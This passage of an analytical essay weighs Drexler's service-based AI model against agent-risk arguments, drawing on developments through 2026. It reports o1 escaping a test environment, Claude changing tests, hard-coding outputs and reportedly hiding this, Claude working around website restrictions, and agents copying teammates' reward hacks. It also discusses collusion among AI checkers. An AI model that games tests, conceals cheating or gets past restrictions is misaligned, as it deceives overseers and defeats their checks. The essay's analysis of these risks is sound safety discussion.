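Ngo had proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan. It would treat imaginary situations the same way as real ones, and people would decide whether to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the planning itself. He argued that a system that can plan around every obstacle in an imaginary world is "one line of outer shell command" away from doing the same in ours, because someone need only describe our world to it and connect its output to something that acts.

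Alexander illustrated the point with an infinitely good version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting language model. To continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence in our present situation, it would have to correctly predict everything such an agent would do, so it would contain an accurate model of the agent. Someone could connect that model to real controls, or training could do so by accident if that earned more reward. Alexander was sure that a question-answering AI could accidentally become an agent, but he could not say whether the chance was 50 percent or 99 percent.

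The argument weakens Drexler's case less than Alexander suggests. Alexander again describes Drexler's proposal as tool AI, but it also includes bounded agents. The debate also assumed that people need a single plan that is powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI and too advanced for them to check. Drexler would split such a project among many systems and reviewers.

But Yudkowsky was right that it takes little to make a predictor act. Developers now routinely run a large language model in a loop with software tools so that it carries out multi-step tasks itself, and they call the result an LLM agent.

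### Drexler's second look

Drexler went back through his report section by section in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought its general account of AI development still fitted well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Developers still trained a model, froze it and released it. The models had learned much about the world from text, without acting in it, so learning and acting were even easier to separate than he had argued. They could also predict what people would approve of, as he had hoped.

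He conceded that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one general model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He judged that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that an AGI agent would be harder to build because developers would have to fit every ability into one system. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered their development likely even though services had made them less valuable.

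Drexler already thought in 2019 that someone would probably build an AGI agent, so the change is in how hard that seems and how soon it might happen. By 2023 there was less reason to expect a long delay, which matters for his plan to have defences ready first.

Drexler also described a danger specific to language models. A model with no goals of its own can play the part of an AI that has them, and the right prompt may make it propose a plan for world conquest. He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than services, and he attributed the interest in building one to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

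Drexler's later essays in *AI Prospects*, a blog he began in 2024, are firmer. *The Resource Frame*, from November 2025 and revised in January 2026, contrasts evolution, which selected whole organisms for survival, with machine learning, in which developers select models for how well they do their tasks. Drexler argues that machine learning by default produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Lasting goals could still come from reinforcement learning, from imitating the people in the training text, or from companies that build AI to maximize profit. He treats these as risks of particular designs and concludes that a unified autonomous agent "seems useless, or worse".

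Drexler adds that the burden of proof is unequal. Anyone who claims that capable AI must become dangerous has to show it for every design, while he only has to show that some designs stay under control. This is a fair reply to people who think dangerous agents are inevitable, but it doesn't address Alexander's question about which designs developers would choose.

### One model, many services

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's report but criticized it on this point. He had understood it to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, but they were instead training one large model and adapting it. A commenter went further, arguing that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that Yudkowsky now looked more prophetic than Drexler. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was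 more general than its predecessors but not obviously more unified. If a successor ever took over the world, he expected it to do so as a coalition of millions of copies.

Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) that he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but he still expects specialists to return, for economic reasons. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. Developers increase the two together, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The computation that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, for 10 times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, for 100 times as many.

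This calculation leaves out whatever each specialist would have to relearn, such as language, and anything a model gains from learning many subjects together. Drexler thinks general models succeeded because making specialists takes experts, who mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and AI companies found it easier to spend money on one big model than to organize those people. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle, leaving general models to specialize in coordination. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools and 59 databases.

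Protein design is a good test because specialized models had dominated it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, then specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their target. The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialized model, had reported 19 percent in earlier experiments. GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature, but a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7 percent to RFdiffusion's 27.8.

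The laboratory experiments were separate, so they allow only a rough comparison, and nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's benchmark result in a laboratory. Still, a general model came close to a specialist at the specialist's own job, and the two worked well together. Alexander had asked whether a system with broad reasoning ability could still be a service. The general model was one here, because designing a protein is a limited task. But his comparison with the car, the crane and the gun now fits poorly. The same GPT-6 models that design proteins also write software, and developers now limit the task they give a system more often than they limit its abilities.

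### What training instils

Alexander's second worry was that training in simulated worlds might produce a general reasoner with humanlike drives. The first general models instead learned mainly by predicting text, which involves no actions or rewards for outcomes in the world. Drexler wrote in 2023 that this made him less concerned about training in humanlike environments, because a model that already knows a lot needs only limited further training for each task.

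Developers have since added a lot of that further training. They give a model problems in programming or mathematics, let it try many approaches and reinforce the ones that succeed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the research institute Yudkowsky founded, argue in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that training for effectiveness makes AIs more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Claude might write code that returned the values needed to pass the tests instead of a general solution, or it might change the tests. Some users reported that it hid the cheating.

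Nobody asked for this behaviour, so Alexander was right that training can produce tendencies its designers did not intend. But the examples show a narrower tendency than the one he feared. A model that rewrites a test has, as far as anyone can tell, no goal beyond passing it. Drexler argued that training for quality and efficiency removes planning for anything beyond the task, and cheating is consistent with that, since it is often the most efficient way to pass. His argument gives much less reason to expect limits on the methods a system uses during the task.

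The disagreement is sharper over long tasks. Soares argued in 2023 that the ability to carry them out goes together with behaving as though the system wants things, because it has to keep steering back towards the same result when obstacles arise. One reply was that a system might work out which action would best achieve an aim without having that aim itself. The question is now less theoretical, because LLM agents carry out tasks that would take a person a day or more, and they have to persist to finish them. It remains uncertain whether persistence within a task develops into goals that outlast it. A record of successful tasks is weak evidence either way, because most tasks give a system no occasion to show such goals.

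### Choosing what to read and run

In 2019 AI systems solved hard problems without deciding for themselves what to look at, and Alexander wondered whether that could last. It did not last, because LLM agents now decide which files to open, what to search for and which programs to run, and use the results to choose their next step. According to 凤凰网, in one of OpenAI's protein designs the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

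This supports Gwern's claim that systems do better when they can choose their own data and experiments. It also fits Drexler's definition of a service, because all the choices serve a job that ends. Good problem-solvers act while they think, so in that weak sense thought and agency have turned out to be hard to separate. Drexler's argument depends only on separating action within a task from having goals outside it.

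A related test is whether an AI built with existing methods can come up with completely new strategies, which Alexander's paperclip example assumed it could not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of 372 mathematical results. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those a standard technique gives, so almost certainly no efficient method exists.

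In *The Mathocalypse*, a post on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long code and the short code that researchers already knew, and builds on it with a strange recursive construction. A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean.

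The proof means that Alexander's example no longer supports his prediction of pressure to build agents. Proving a theorem is a bounded task, and a system working on one found an approach that specialists had not found. If services can be this inventive, developers do not need an AGI agent to get new ideas. The proof doesn't show that Alexander misjudged the systems of 2019, since he did not have the systems of 2026 in mind.

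The proof also exposes a weakness in the last step of the paperclip example, where a person looks over the AI's plans. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Mathematicians could still trust this proof because Lean checks every step. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a military plan. Drexler wants people to choose among excellent options, but the more original those options are, the more people will depend on other AIs to explain them.

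### Agents for sale

Drexler expected customers to pay for results, whether or not an agent produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the market more simply in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, saying that companies make AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

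Consumers have since adopted agents quickly. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, all without being asked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had signed up for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

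These products settle one part of the old dispute by showing that people will pay for general AI that acts. Karnofsky's hope that people would do all the acting themselves now has little support. Drexler always expected AI to act. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), he says that so-called agentic systems organize work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own, which fits an agent that fixes a bug and stops.

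It fits a personal assistant less well. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler to argue that AI systems have no drives of their own, and observes that they sit idle until someone asks them something. An assistant that acts unprompted no longer sits idle, even if its goals still come from its user. Looking after someone's affairs also has no natural end, so the only limits on the job are the permissions and spending limits that the company and the user set. Such an assistant has the breadth of an AGI agent, but it works for a person who can switch it off, and it does not redesign itself. It is best described as a loosely bounded agent, and its maker has a reason to loosen the bounds further whenever customers ask for more convenience.

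### Research without a self-improving machine

AI research is a more important test, because Drexler thought it could speed up without an AGI agent. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if the true share is half that, Alexander was wrong to expect that automating AI research would be nobody's first choice, because one of the leading companies is doing it as fast as it can.

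Drexler was right about the general form. Agents run experiments and write code, and the company uses the results to train another model, which it tests before release. No running system rewrites itself, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler mocks the term "self-improvement" by asking where the self is. But he imagined many separate tools for different parts of the research, and Anthropic's figure is for one family of general models. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two OpenAI researchers who said in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

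When Claude helps to train the next Claude, the feedback loop still runs through an organization, and people can stop it between versions. That makes it safer than a machine that alters itself while it runs. This advantage shrinks as the models take over more of the decisions, because a flaw in one model could then affect how its successor is trained and tested. Drexler's claim that automated research needs no AGI agent has held so far. He also claims that people can leave the inner loop and keep control of the whole process, but that depends on whether their checks still work when AI does most of the checking.

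### Restrictions and independent checks

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

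Drexler's argument for bounded tasks depends on the objective penalizing side effects and resource use. He holds that strong optimization then reduces side effects. If training rewards finishing a task and does not penalize getting past a barrier on the way, optimization encourages getting past it. Claude did not need to want survival or power for this to happen. The incidents therefore give little support to Bostrom's picture of an agent with open-ended goals, but they do show that a short task is not automatically safe.

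Drexler's second defence is to have AIs check one another. He republished that part of his report in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), which treats collusion as a problem in game theory. He writes that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and interact over repeated rounds in which they can watch one another's actions. Developers can therefore make collusion harder by varying the systems, giving them rival roles, and limiting contact between them.

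Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) shows that agents can start cheating when they do see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

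Drexler could fairly answer that Vaid's agents had the kind of contact he advises against. But agents that share work in a team usually have that contact, because it helps them do the job. The study also describes imitation, which Drexler's analysis does not cover. Colluding systems need a common aim and some confidence that the others will keep to it, which is why Drexler thinks large numbers make collusion fragile. Agents that copy what they saw need neither, so a bad habit has more chances to spread in a larger connected group. Independent checks may still work, but the checkers have to be kept from seeing the work habits of the systems they check, and a company that uses copies of one model for both jobs gives up much of the variety Drexler asks for.

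### Non-agentic and distributed AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, favors building at least some powerful systems that are not agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting on the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both include estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would do harm.

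This is closer to Karnofsky's tool AI than to Drexler's services, and Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo's planning system applies to it, since anyone could connect a good enough predictor to something that acts. The guardrail is the more promising use because companies could keep the agents their customers want and would only have to accept the burden of having another system approve what the agents do.

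Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a world much more like Drexler's. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that general intelligence may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss dangers that arise between them. They propose letting agents interact inside controlled markets, with audits, reputations, human oversight, and limits on what passes between the market and the outside world. In 2019, Drexler had asked for research on when a network of services turns into something riskier. The DeepMind proposal takes up that question for networks of agents. Vaid's results suggest that it should give high priority to rules for what agents can see of one another's work.
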